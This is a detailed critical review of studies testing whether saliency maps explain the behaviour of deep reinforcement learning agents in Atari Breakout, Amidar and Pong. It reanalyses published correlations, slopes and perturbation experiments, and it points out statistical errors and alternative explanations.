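The true relationship during play is the same in both cases, but the correlations are very different. The published values are therefore weak evidence about whether salience and reward are related while the agent is alive. Using only the steps before either game ends would fix this.

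Comparing salience at one moment with a running total of reward isn't ideal. If salience dips briefly and the agent makes a mistake that loses points, salience may soon return to normal, but the total stays lower than it would have been. The correlation could therefore be weak even if every mistake came with a dip.

### Did the edits change play or only the recorded reward?

Researchers often calculate an Atari agent's reward from changes in the score, as Foley, Tosch and colleagues noted in 2018. If the program in this experiment calculated reward from the edited score, the edits would have changed the recorded reward even if the agent had played as before. Neither the paper nor the instructions that Atrey and colleagues released with their code explain how they avoided this.

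The results suggest that it wasn't a serious problem. If the program had counted every change in the false score as reward, the recorded total would have followed the display, and the decremented score would have shown a long, steady fall. If it had counted only increases, the random score would have seemed to help the agent a great deal. The random score changes about 80 times in 1,000 steps, and each change would have added about 33 points on average, giving the agent nearly 2,700 points it never earned. Instead, Atrey and colleagues report that the random score hurt performance.

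A bookkeeping error also can't make an agent die sooner. Replaying actions recorded in an ordinary game couldn't either, because in Amidar the same actions lead to the same result. So the agent was probably choosing its own actions in the edited games, and the false scores probably changed those actions.

### Steady salience doesn't rule out the hypothesis

Atrey and colleagues concluded that a correlation, such as the one between a rising score and persistent salience, doesn't imply causation. They are right that the rising score doesn't cause the salience, since the score was still salient when it was fixed or falling. But Hypothesis 2 is about whether the score guides the agent's actions, which is a different question.

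An agent can depend on the score without the salience changing when the number does. Suppose an agent has two actions, up and right, and some feature of the digits, $x$, affects its choice:

$$z_{\text{up}} = 2x, \qquad z_{\text{right}} = 1$$

The agent goes up 27% of the time when $x = 0$ and 73% when $x = 1$. But the slope of $z_{\text{up}}$ with respect to the score $x$ is 2 in both cases, so the Jacobian saliency is the same.

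This example applies less well to object saliency, which compares the digits with a blank background and so would change with $x$. The steady object saliency is therefore somewhat better evidence against this kind of dependence, though a real network could respond strongly to the presence of any digits and still output different actions for different numbers.

### What the drop in reward shows

The saliency maps correctly showed that the agent depends on the displayed score in some way, a weakness that would be hard to notice by watching it play. The agent evidently played worse when the score was wrong. This drop in reward also shows that the score affects the actor and not only the critic, since the critic doesn't choose the actions.

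What the agent uses the score for is less clear. Atrey and colleagues single out the reset and random scores as the harmful ones. That doesn't fit a lookup table based on exact scores, because a fixed score would keep returning the same entry and should also do a lot of damage. Sudden jumps in the score may be the cause. Frequent changes alone don't seem to be enough, because the decremented score changes at every step, at least until it reaches zero.

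The agent may also just be sensitive to unfamiliar screens. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent did much worse after they filled in a single line segment, so a drop in reward after an unusual change is not surprising. To check this, one could leave the real score alone and put similar changing digits in another corner of the screen. If these lowered reward as much as changing the score did, there would be little reason to think the score has a special role.

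The experiment also didn't measure whether the agent followed similar paths, the behaviour named in the hypothesis. Reward is a poor substitute because an agent can lose points either by leaving its usual route or by following it at the wrong time and running into an enemy. Toybox gives the player's position at every step, so the routes would be easy to compare directly. A stricter test would pause the game at the junction described earlier and change only the score, from 40 to 95. If the agent uses the score as a guide, it should become more likely to turn left, even with an enemy coming from that direction.

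Atrey and colleagues are still right that the salience of the score didn't predict how much each edit would hurt the agent's performance. But this is a lot to ask of a saliency map, which compares parts of the screen, not ways of changing the same part. This experiment scrambled only the score. A fairer test would also scramble the enemies and the coloured lines, each in separate games, and check whether scrambling the most salient of the three reduces the agent's reward the most.

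## Does saliency on Amidar enemies show that the agent avoids them?

Because the player loses a life by touching an enemy, one would expect an Amidar agent to watch the enemies, though not to depend on the score. Atrey and colleagues saw that the enemies were highlighted on the saliency maps at some moments and not at others, and that enemies close to the player tended to be brighter. They proposed, as Hypothesis 3, that the enemy's salience means the agent has learned to identify enemies close to it and therefore successfully avoids colliding with them.

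### Two steps

Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of an ordinary game. In each frame, they measured each of the five enemies' distance from the player (the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap) and the average saliency in a small box around that enemy. They then looked for a correlation between distance and saliency for each enemy separately.

In the second step, they moved the enemies that were salient at each time step closer to the player and farther away, and measured their salience again. In ordinary play, an enemy's distance changes along with other things, such as where the player is on its route, so moving only the enemy isolates the effect of distance.

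The table gives the correlation, $r$, with its p-value in brackets. A negative correlation means that closer enemies are brighter, as the hypothesis predicts.

| Enemy | Object, ordinary play | Object, moved | Perturbation, ordinary play | Perturbation, moved | Jacobian, ordinary play | Jacobian, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 (0.26) | −0.001 (0.97) | −0.204 (7.0 × 10⁻¹⁰) | −0.126 (0.01) | −0.055 (0.08) | 0 (0) |
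| 2 | −0.298 (0.35) | 0.039 (0.68) | −0.191 (1.1 × 10⁻⁹) | 0.132 (0.16) | −0.145 (4.2 × 10⁻⁶) | 0 (0) |
| 3 | 0.119 (0.00016) | −0.022 (0.79) | −0.283 (6.0 × 10⁻²⁰) | −0.008 (0.92) | −0.113 (0.00036) | 0 (0) |
| 4 | −0.275 (8.3 × 10⁻¹⁹) | −0.028 (0.75) | −0.320 (2.6 × 10⁻²⁵) | 0.003 (0.98) | −0.087 (0.0060) | 0 (0) |
| 5 | 0.047 (0.13) | −0.063 (0.47) | −0.217 (3.4 × 10⁻¹²) | 0.032 (0.71) | −0.076 (0.02) | 0 (0) |

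### Ordinary play

Either the correlation or the p-value published for enemy 2 must be wrong. With 1,000 frames, a correlation of −0.298 would have a p-value below 10⁻²⁰, but the published p-value is 0.35. A correlation of −0.0298 would give 0.35, so someone probably misplaced the decimal point.

With that corrected, object saliency showed no consistent pattern. Enemy 4 was brighter when it was close, enemy 3 was brighter when it was far away, and the brightness of the other three had almost no relationship to distance.

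Under perturbation saliency, all five enemies were brighter when they were closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. The correlations for Jacobian saliency were also negative for all five, but weaker. The main text focuses on object saliency and says the other two methods also showed "no correlation", which is not true of the first step.

So the correlation Atrey and colleagues had noticed by eye was in the data, at least for perturbation maps. They present the case as a warning that people see correlations that aren't there, but it is a poor example of that.

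The relationship is still weak, with distance accounting for 4% to 10% of the variation in perturbation saliency. As in the score experiment, the tiny p-values exaggerate the evidence because their calculation assumes that neighbouring frames are independent.

Part of the pattern may come from the blur, which spills over from a close enemy onto the player. Object saliency, which covers only the enemy, is the only method without a consistent pattern. But Jacobian saliency doesn't use a blur either, so the blur can't explain its negative correlations.

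### After the enemies moved

Most of the correlations vanished in the second step. Only enemy 1's correlation for perturbation saliency had a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold, and one such result among ten could easily be chance. Atrey and colleagues concluded that salience depends on distance very weakly at best.

This conclusion needs a reasonable amount of data. They don't report how many moved enemies they measured, but one can estimate the number by rearranging the formula for $t$ from the score experiment:

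$$n = 2 + \frac{t^2(1-r^2)}{r^2}$$

For enemy 5 and object saliency, the p-value of 0.47 corresponds to a $t$ of about 0.72, and with $r = -0.063$ this gives a sample size $n$ of about 133. The same calculation gives about 110 to 150 for enemies 2 to 5, and around 400 for enemy 1, which Atrey and colleagues say was salient more often.

With 130 measurements and a correlation near zero, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) runs from −0.17 to 0.17. The second step therefore can't rule out a weak relationship, but it does seem to rule out correlations as strong as those perturbation saliency showed for enemies 2 to 5 in ordinary play.

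However, the correlations in the two steps aren't really comparable. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is, and it shrinks if the distances cover a narrower range. Atrey and colleagues also report the slopes, which did not vanish. For enemy 4 and object saliency, the correlation fell from −0.275 to −0.028, but the slope steepened slightly, from −0.008 to −0.011. For enemy 1 and perturbation saliency, the slope became seven times as steep.

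The likely reason is that the moves covered a much smaller range of distances than the enemies do in play. That leaves the slopes very uncertain. Enemy 4's slope for object saliency could be anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.06, a range that includes both no effect and an effect ten times as large as the one in ordinary play.

The tables for this step also contain mistakes. A slope and its correlation must have the same sign, but enemies 4 and 5 have negative slopes and positive correlations for perturbation saliency.

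The Jacobian results are worse, because every slope, correlation and p-value is exactly zero. A slope of zero should have a p-value of 1, not 0. If the salience had never changed, the correlation would be undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Atrey and colleagues take the zeros to suggest that distance has no impact on Jacobian saliency. A bug in the program seems at least as likely, so the numbers can't be used as evidence either way.

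The second step is therefore inconclusive. It would have been most useful for perturbation saliency, where there was a correlation to explain.

### Distance is a crude measure of danger

An agent that avoids enemies may not care whether one is 60 or 90 pixels away. Suppose it reacts only to enemies within a short range, and that an enemy's salience is 1 inside this range and 0 outside it. If the enemy's distance is spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and it is within range for a fraction $q$ of the time, the correlation is

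$$r = -\sqrt{3q(1-q)}$$

Even if salience depends entirely on distance, $r$ is only −0.24 when the enemy is within range in 20 of 1,000 frames. This may be realistic, because a good player would have few close encounters. Comparing the enemies right next to the player with all the others would have been better.

Distance also doesn't measure which way an enemy is moving or how far it must travel to reach the player. An enemy 30 pixels away and approaching along the player's line is more dangerous than one 10 pixels away that is leaving, or that is on a neighbouring line and has to go round a box to reach the player.

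### Changing how the enemies move

As in the Breakout study, the last part of the hypothesis went untested: Atrey and colleagues measured the enemies' salience but not whether the agent avoids them. Tosch and colleagues had tested this in Toybox, with an agent that they also trained by A2C. They let it play against enemies that followed four different rules:

- **Lookup table:** the enemies follow the fixed paths that the agent met in training.
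- **Amidar movement:** they move diagonally, as in the usual account of the original game.
- **Random:** they choose a random direction at every junction.
- **Target:** they turn at random until the player is in their line of sight, then head for the player.

The enemies normally start far from the player, so the agent scored well at first under every rule. It had fewer chances to score later, as the enemies got closer.

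Tosch and colleagues then started the enemies close to the player. To their surprise, the agent still did well. They found that it was using up its jumps at the start of the game, which let it pass through the enemies.

Tosch and colleagues disabled the jump button. This made little difference when the enemies started in their usual places, but when they started close by, the agent died quickly under every rule except the lookup table. Tosch and colleagues took this as a sign that their agents may have memorised where the enemies usually go, without learning to avoid them.

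Memorisation would explain this result. If the agent has learned a route that happens to miss the enemies' usual paths, it is safe as long as they keep to those paths. Once they go elsewhere, an agent that doesn't react to enemies will walk into them.

But the contrast between the rules has a simpler explanation. Enemies that follow the lookup table jump back to their usual paths after being moved. The agent survived under that rule and died when the enemies stayed beside it. Even a player who was good at avoiding enemies might die quickly when surrounded by faster enemies and unable to jump.

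To rule this out, we would need to know whether anyone can survive such a start. In their HackAtari study, Blüml and colleagues had people practise 15 Atari games and then play an altered version of each. Scores went up on 13 of the 15, so those alterations had not made the games harder. The Toybox test has no such human comparison.

The jumps might have been more informative. If the agent jumps early only when enemies are close, it must be detecting them, which is the middle part of Hypothesis 3. If it jumps early in every game, the early jumps are just a habit that happened to help. Tosch and colleagues don't say which.

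### Other evidence of memorised routes

Witty and colleagues made a smaller change in their own copy of Amidar. Before each game, they moved one of the five enemies between 1 and 20 steps along its usual path, so it followed that path slightly ahead of or behind schedule. An agent that watches the enemies should cope with this easily.

Their DQN agent seems to have done badly when the timing of a single enemy changed. They don't state its score in the text, but two comparisons give an estimate. The agent that began its training games with random actions earned nearly twice as much as the ordinary one on the altered games. With a shifted enemy, this random-start agent came close to the reward of an agent trained on shifted enemies, which was 74% of what the ordinary agent earned in the normal game. By this estimate, the ordinary agent earned roughly 40% of its usual reward when the enemy was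 shifted.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, changed only how the characters look, not the rules. In one version of Amidar they drew the enemies as pigs, and in another they drew the player as a paint roller.

| Agent | Ordinary game | Enemies drawn as pigs | Player drawn as a paint roller |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 565 | 555 | 150 |
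| DQN | 389 | 314 | 71 |

Redrawing the enemies barely changed the PPO agent's score, and the DQN agent's drop is within the margin of error. Redrawing the player reduced their scores by 73% and 82%, respectively. These results fit agents that follow a memorised route, because such agents need to know where they are on the route but not what the enemies look like. They also fit Atrey and colleagues' observation that the player's figure is almost always salient. However, the evidence is limited because an agent that avoids anything that moves would avoid the redrawn enemies too.

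Freeway provides a clearer case. Blüml and colleagues stopped all the cars at the edge of the screen, so the chicken could walk straight across, but the PPO agent's score fell from 32 to 7 and the DQN agent's from 27 to 9. These agents had therefore not just learned to wait for a gap between cars. A third agent, C51, scored 33 with the cars stopped and 34 in the ordinary game, so not every agent has this weakness.

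None of these experiments is conclusive alone, and they involve different agents, but together they make it fairly likely that many Amidar agents survive mainly because their routes happen to miss the enemies. Training could easily produce such routes. Running into an enemy reduces the reward, so the algorithm makes the moves that led there less probable. If the enemies take the same paths in every game, it eventually settles on a route that avoids contact with them.

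### What a correct map of such an agent would show

If an agent's actions depended only on its own position, covering an enemy would not change its logits. The enemies would have zero saliency at every distance, and the map would correctly show that the agent ignores them.

Enemies were sometimes salient in Atrey and colleagues' maps, so the agent can't have ignored them completely. But an agent can use enemies without avoiding them. Because the enemies follow fixed paths, an agent can use their positions to track time, much as it could use the score.

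Suppose the player reaches a junction where it can turn left or go straight on. Enemy 1 is close by and about to leave the passage on the left. Enemy 3 is on the far side of the board, and in every training game it reached the top corner just as the passage became clear. The agent has learned to turn left when enemy 3 is in that corner:

$$z_{\text{left}} = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if enemy 3 is in the corner} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad z_{\text{straight}} = 1$$

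With enemy 3 in the corner, the agent turns left 88% of the time. Covering enemy 3 reduces this to 27% and changes one logit by 3, which gives a saliency of 4.5. Covering enemy 1 changes nothing, so its saliency is zero. The map correctly shows how each enemy affects the agent's choice, even though it is bright on a distant, harmless enemy and dark on the one that could kill the player.

In its usual games this agent gets past enemy 1 every time, so it would seem to be avoiding that enemy. If we moved enemy 1 back into the passage, the agent would turn left and die. If we held enemy 3 back a few steps, the agent would probably miss its turn, even though enemy 3 was never near it. Witty and colleagues' agent may have failed for this reason.

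For an agent like this, there is no reason to expect closer enemies to be brighter. The lack of a clear relationship between brightness and distance is therefore evidence against Hypothesis 3, but not against the maps. The maps may have been accurate, and people may have misunderstood the agent.

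## Do these results show that saliency maps cannot explain an agent?

If the Amidar maps were accurate and people misunderstood the agent, the explanation was at fault, not the maps. Atrey and colleagues still draw a conclusion about saliency maps in general, which they state more strongly in some places than in others.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that the maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships" between concepts and behaviour. In the discussion just before that, they write that "saliency maps alone cannot be reliably used to infer explanations" and need support from other methods. The word "alone" is important because it leaves open that maps could help explain an agent when combined with those methods. Elsewhere they allow that maps "may still be an effective tool for exploring hypotheses".

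Atrey and colleagues also worded their abstract in two ways. In a version of the paper where they still promise to release their code "upon publication", they write that saliency maps "are" an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. In the abstract for the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations, where they presented the work, they write that the maps are "best viewed as" an exploratory tool. The conference wording is probably the later one. Although they kept the blunt title, this wording is slightly softer because it is advice about how to use the maps.

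All these wordings concern behaviour over many frames. A map could still help explain, in a limited sense, why the network gave a particular output on a single frame.

### The argument from the experiments

Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers use saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour in terms of concepts such as tunnels and enemies.
2. These explanations are causal: the agent has learned to detect the concept, and this affects how it plays.
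3. If such an explanation is true, the concept's salience should change, or stay the same, in a predictable way when someone changes the game.
4. In three cases, the salience did not behave as predicted.
5. The maps therefore suggested explanations that were false or at least unsupported.
6. So researchers can't rely on saliency maps alone to explain behaviour.

The survey supports the starting point well, since 40 of its 46 claims explain behaviour. Treating the explanations as causal is also fair, because anyone who writes that an agent aims at tunnels means that the tunnel affects where it sends the ball.

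The predictions are less secure. The tunnel prediction assumes the agent treats every part of the wall alike, and the enemy prediction assumes danger depends on distance. The results were also less clear than the argument requires, because in ordinary play enemy 4 was brighter when it was close to the player, even under object saliency, the method Atrey and colleagues emphasise.

The final step depends on these three explanations being typical. The survey can't establish that, because it shows only that researchers left most of their explanations untested, and an untested explanation may well be true.

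### Are the maps wrong, or the explanations?

"Saliency maps can't explain an agent" could mean that the maps misrepresent what the network's output depends on, that people's explanations go beyond the evidence, or that no map alone can establish a claim about concepts. The experiments provide much more evidence about some of these claims than others.

| Test | Maps misreport the output | Explanation lacks support | A map alone is not enough |
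|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout tunnel | No evidence | Yes, if it covers tunnels anywhere in the wall | Yes, because the original map fits several explanations |
| Amidar score | Some evidence against | Yes, as to how the agent uses the score | Yes, because similar salience went with different play |
| Amidar enemies | No evidence | Yes, as to avoiding nearby enemies | Yes, because an agent could also use enemies to keep time |

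To show that a saliency map is wrong about what an agent's output depends on, a researcher has to measure that dependence in some other way. The tunnel and enemy tests did not do this, since they compared saliency maps with other saliency maps or with distances. When the tunnel moved left and became less salient, the map may have correctly shown that this agent's output depends less on tunnels there. The score test gives some evidence that the maps are accurate, because they marked the digits as important and changing the digits did change how the agent played.

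Other researchers criticize the maps themselves. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) says that perturbation-based explanations "lack faithfulness", and proposes training a network to draw the maps instead. The training pushes the map for the chosen action away from the maps for other actions and from its own inverse, in which bright and dark areas are swapped. This might produce more accurate maps, but even an accurate map would mislead people if the pixels it highlights belong to the wrong concept.

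Atrey and colleagues' experiments are mainly about people's explanations. In their discussion, they list three difficulties: people see associations that aren't there, experiments can contradict what seemed obvious from watching, and two things that change together over time may have a common cause. All three are problems with what people infer, and they could arise even if the maps were perfect.

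### Why a better map might not be enough

Atrey and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on their experiments. They point out that "many semantic concepts may map to the same set of pixels". If blurring those pixels changes the output, the researcher still doesn't know which concept mattered.

The three miniature Breakout agents described earlier respond to different things, but filling the whole tunnel gives all three the same saliency.

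A more detailed map would identify the agent that can't distinguish a tunnel from a dent. Suppose we put back one missing brick at a time and record the change in the logits. For the two agents that respond to an open column, any single brick closes the tunnel, so every position in it gets a saliency of 4.5. For the agent that responds to the bottom brick, the bottom position gets 4.5 and the rest get zero.

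But the saliency map would still be the same for the agent that aims at any open column and the one that aims only at column 1. To tell the two agents apart, someone has to open a different column.

The difference between a saliency map and an experiment is partly one of degree. Atrey and colleagues describe saliency maps as interventions, meaning that each map records the results of many small experiments on the pixels. These experiments are usually the same for every frame and every claim, but testing a claim about tunnels requires changes chosen to distinguish it from rival explanations.

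This argument does not have the weaknesses of the three case studies, and it would hold even if all three had produced the opposite results.

The score test shows only that the score's salience was not enough to predict the agent's play. The agent played differently while the score's salience stayed much the same. Atrey and colleagues describe this result as "similar saliency maps", but they measured only the average saliency in a box around the score. The rest of the map could have changed a great deal, for example around the player or the enemies.

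### Two games and one kind of agent

All the experiments used agents trained with A2C on Breakout and Amidar. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model "arbitrary" and write that they emphasize methods of explanation, not the explanations themselves.

This reply is good enough to show that a saliency map can mislead people, since that takes only one clear case, which can come from any agent. It doesn't work well for showing how often maps mislead, because that may depend on the game and the training algorithm.

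Atrey and colleagues watched several episodes and looked for "atypical, interesting or popular behaviors", so their three hypotheses are not a random sample. Even if they were a random sample and all three were false, a true failure rate as low as 37% would be compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05.

### No case with a known answer

A positive control checks that a test gives the right answer in a case where the researcher already knows it. Here, the control would be an agent known to aim at tunnels, whose saliency map should pass the tunnel test. Atrey and colleagues had no such agent, so we don't know whether any agent's map could pass.

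This affects how much we can conclude from a failure. Suppose an agent is equally likely to aim at tunnels or not, and agents that don't aim at them fail the test 95% of the time. If agents that do aim at them fail 10% of the time, a failure makes it 90% likely that the agent doesn't aim at tunnels. If they fail 80% of the time, a failure makes it only 54% likely.

Greydanus and colleagues' hint-pixel experiment was a positive control for their saliency method, but not for the tunnel test. A researcher could make one for the tunnel test by writing a program that always sends the ball towards an open column, then training a network to imitate it on walls with tunnels in many places. After confirming that the network still aims for the open column on new walls, the researcher would move the tunnel and compare the saliency maps.

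Atrey and colleagues could reply that a failed control would also count against saliency maps. If salience didn't follow the tunnel even in a network that does aim at tunnels, the test would be useless, but so would reading a bright tunnel as a sign of aiming. That seems right, so the missing control weakens their case that this agent doesn't aim at tunnels more than it weakens their advice not to trust the map.

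### Reward in place of behaviour

In the score test, Atrey and colleagues used reward "as a summary of agent behavior", although their hypothesis was about the agent's path.

This doesn't matter for part of the argument. In a deterministic game such as Amidar, the same actions from the same start earn the same reward, so a real difference in reward means that the agent acted differently. That is enough to show that the agent can behave differently even when the score is similarly salient.

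The correlations don't show that saliency maps cannot explain an agent. They use the size of the change in reward to measure how much the agent's play changed, but an agent could take a completely different route and earn the same number of points, or make one wrong turn, die, and lose most of its reward. A weak correlation between salience and reward therefore doesn't rule out a strong one between salience and the agent's choices.

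### Unfamiliar screens

A prediction may fail only because the agent responds differently to an unfamiliar screen. Atrey and colleagues address this by changing the game state, which guarantees a valid screen, but that screen may still be unfamiliar to the agent.

Some unfamiliarity is unavoidable, because if two explanations agree about everything the agent does in its usual games, only an unusual state can separate them. Defenders of saliency maps also have only limited grounds for objecting to unfamiliar states, since blurring a ball or covering an enemy to make a map produces a screen that the agent never saw in training.

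The objection does justify a preference for small changes. Moving an Amidar enemy along its line puts a familiar figure in a plausible place. Plugging a Breakout tunnel with one brick produces a wall much like those the agent sees while digging. Shifting the whole wall or starting the score display at 3,000 is more drastic, which makes a failure harder to interpret.

### Judging the maps by eye

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that Atrey and colleagues relied on inspecting maps by eye both to form their hypotheses and to check them. This would be a serious problem for a paper that criticises other researchers for interpreting maps subjectively.

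Forming a hypothesis by eye is harmless as long as someone then tests it properly. The objection to checking one by eye applies to the Breakout test, for which Atrey and colleagues give no measurements, but not to the two Amidar tests, in which they measured salience and calculated correlations.

The Breakout maps also show how easily such inspection goes wrong. In the main text, Atrey and colleagues write that red areas show which pixels matter for choosing an action, and they point to the high salience on the tunnel. In the caption to the same maps, they assign blue to action selection and red to the estimate of reward, which matches Greydanus and colleagues' colours. If the caption is right and the bright patch was red, the patch showed salience for the critic, which estimates reward, rather than for action selection. The original map would then have been weak evidence that the agent was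 aiming at the tunnel, even before anyone moved it.

### The limits that Atrey and colleagues give

Atrey and colleagues tested only agents without recurrent memory. They expect parts of their method to work for agents with recurrent memory, but not the repeated changes within a game. Making one change and comparing immediately would avoid most of this problem.

This limit matters especially for the tunnel claim, because the agent in which Greydanus and colleagues described a "tunneling mode" had a recurrent memory. Atrey and colleagues' result therefore can't show directly that Greydanus and colleagues were wrong about their agent.

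They also accept that researchers don't always need Toybox. Researchers could make all the altered Breakout frames by editing pixels, they write, though this may be more tedious. Checking for correlation can also sometimes rule out a hypothesis before any experiment, because statistical dependence is "almost always" necessary for causation.

That "almost" matters in Amidar, where enemies are harmless while the agent is jumping. Suppose distant enemies have a salience of 0.2, while close ones have a salience of 0 during a jump and 1 otherwise. If the agent is jumping in 80% of its close encounters, close enemies also average 0.2. Distance would then not correlate with salience, even though the agent watches close enemies carefully whenever they can hurt it.

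The positive half of the paper's conclusion, that saliency maps are useful for exploring, has less support than the negative half. In one good example, a map highlighted the score display, which led the researchers to discover that false scores harm the agent's play. But they didn't compare the hypotheses people form from saliency maps with those they form from ordinary video. If both kinds were equally likely to be true, the maps would add little beyond more hypotheses to test.

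### How surveys treat the conclusion

Reviews of the field have accepted some of this criticism without rejecting saliency maps. Saulières's survey refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of the maps in reinforcement learning. It sorts methods by whether they explain an agent's whole policy, a particular sequence of steps, or one action in one situation, and it places saliency maps in the last group. This modest role fits what a map measures. Most of the claims that Atrey and colleagues collected went further, describing agents' strategies.

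*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also urges caution, because techniques from the wider field of explainable AI are described there as hard to adapt to reinforcement learning, where decisions depend on one another over time and an agent may not observe everything relevant. But the survey also says that saliency maps partly solve the problem of matching what a network has learned to human concepts, by "linking model internals to human-understandable rationales". Atrey and colleagues mainly object that a map doesn't establish this link, and that researchers have usually supplied it themselves.

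## Have later studies found that saliency predicts behaviour?

If a saliency map shows what an agent depends on, it should help a researcher predict which changes to a game will hurt the agent's performance. Atrey and colleagues' score test couldn't check this properly, because it changed only one part of the Amidar screen. Beylier and colleagues later compared the effects of changing salient and less salient parts of the Breakout screen, and their maps predicted the results well. However, the maps predicted only which objects the agent depends on, and most of the claims that Atrey and colleagues surveyed go further than that.

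### Measuring the maps

Beylier and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They write that reading a few maps by eye is prone to "post-hoc storytelling and confirmation bias", and they replace it with an attention profile, which gives the share of saliency that falls on each object. (Their agents have no built-in attention mechanism, so "attention" here just means saliency.)

Their main saliency method is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the network's output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 2 to its activity, the inputs get 6 and 4. This continues down to the pixels, and the total relevance stays the same at every layer.

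The profile takes two passes. One goes from the output to the last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons, and keeps the neurons that hold 90% of the relevance. The other goes from each of those neurons to the screen. The attention on object $o_j$ is then

$$h(o_j) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S} R_k(x)\,R_j^{(k)}(x), \qquad R_j^{(k)}(x) = \sum_{p\in P_j} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

Here $X$ is a set of 50 inputs, each a stack of four frames, and $S$ is the set of neurons kept. $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output, $R_p^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to that neuron, and $P_j$ is the set of pixels that belong to the object. If two neurons have relevances of 0.7 and 0.3, and the ball accounts for 20% of the pixel relevance for the first and 60% for the second, the attention on the ball is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32.

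Atrey and colleagues averaged saliency over a box, but this formula adds it up, which favours large objects. If a ball has 4 pixels with a relevance of 10 each and the bricks have 600 pixels with 0.1 each, the bricks get 60% of the attention, although each ball pixel has a hundred times the relevance of a brick pixel. Beylier and colleagues saw this kind of effect in Pong, where doubling the size of the ball raised the attention on it before training started. A figure of 60% on the bricks therefore means little by itself, but it is more informative when compared with another agent's 20%, because every agent gets the same 50 inputs.

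Their method has five parts, which they intend as safeguards:

1. Measure the maps with the profile instead of judging them by eye.
2. Compare agents trained under different conditions, so that a bias towards large objects affects all of them.
3. Test whether the agents' behaviour fits the profile, for example by changing the game.
4. Follow the profile through training. The inputs stay the same, so any change must come from the network's weights.
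5. Repeat the analysis with other saliency methods.

Testing behaviour answers Atrey and colleagues most directly. Beylier and colleagues agree that a profile alone can't show whether the agent uses the features the profile marks.

### Recolouring the bricks

For the Breakout test, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN. QR-DQN is a version of DQN that estimates a range of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. The profile covered the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the displayed score.

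At first, all the agents shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle, before they were scoring much better. Later, attention on the bricks rose again in the DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed low in the others. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks.

| Algorithm | Usual score | Attention on bricks | Effect of recolouring the bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
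| DQN | about 200 | about 60% | Severe drop in score |
| QR-DQN | about 400 | about 60% | Severe drop in score |
| A2C | about 400 | about 20% | Almost none |
| PPO | about 400 | about 20% | Almost none |

As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

The QR-DQN row is the most useful because the attention profile revealed a difference that the scores did not. The QR-DQN agents were more fragile than the A2C and PPO agents, even though they played equally well in the ordinary game.

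The main weakness is that the forty agents use only four algorithms. If two of the four collapse, there is a one in six chance that they are the two with the most attention on the bricks by coincidence. The algorithms also come in related pairs, so any difference between DQN and QR-DQN on one side and A2C and PPO on the other could be responsible for the collapse.

Beylier and colleagues partly dealt with this by varying attention within a single algorithm. DQN stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. They tried buffers of 100 to 1 million steps, and larger buffers raised attention on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with the recoloured bricks. It is therefore hard to attribute the result only to differences between two families of algorithm, but it rests on three agents per setting, and the effect was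 weaker for QR-DQN.

The control isn't very informative, because the wall wasn't one of the four objects in the profile and so the profile made no prediction about it. Recolouring the ball or paddle would have been a better control, since A2C and PPO agents presumably give those most of their attention. If the agents coped with that too, they would be robust to changes of colour, and their low attention on the bricks would not explain why they did well. HackAtari already has versions of Breakout with a recoloured ball and paddle, so this would be easy to try.

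The DQN agents' collapse after the colour change shows that they needed the bricks to look familiar, but it doesn't show that they used the arrangement of the bricks to decide where to send the ball. Beylier and colleagues' code converts each frame to greyscale, so the agents received bricks of a different brightness. The bricks stayed where they were and the ball bounced off them as before. Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent collapsed even when the change was an added rectangle that had no part in the game.

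The PPO agents' low attention fits Tosch and colleagues' finding that their PPO agent sent the ball to much the same places whatever the wall looked like. But an agent that recognised bricks of any colour and aimed at gaps between them would also have played as well after the recolouring. One would have to move or remove bricks to rule this out.

Beylier and colleagues repeated the profiles with three other methods (gradients, the blur that Greydanus and colleagues used, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image). With all three, DQN and QR-DQN agents put a lot of attention on the bricks. But SmoothGrad also gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did, so someone using only SmoothGrad would have had less reason to predict that those agents would be fine.

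### Two balls in Pong

In another experiment, Beylier and colleagues wrote their own Pong game so they could control which objects earned rewards. (An earlier workshop paper, *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, also compared agents' attention on three versions of Pong.) A white ball works as in ordinary Pong, and the versions differ in how a second, yellow ball is used.

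| Version | White ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|
| Single | +1 for scoring a point, −1 for a miss | Absent |
| Distractor | Same | Bounces around but earns nothing |
| Dual | Same | +1 for each hit, −1 for each miss |

The two balls set off in the same horizontal direction but one goes up and the other down, so the agent has to choose which to hit first.

Beylier and colleagues trained 50 A2C agents on each version. The distractor agents put more attention on the white ball, and the dual agents put more on the yellow one. They measured how distinct the two groups were using a statistic called R, which is 0 if profiles are as similar between groups as within them and 1 if the groups separate completely. R was 0.97. The p-value was 0.01, the lowest their test could give, because it compared the real grouping with only 99 random ones.

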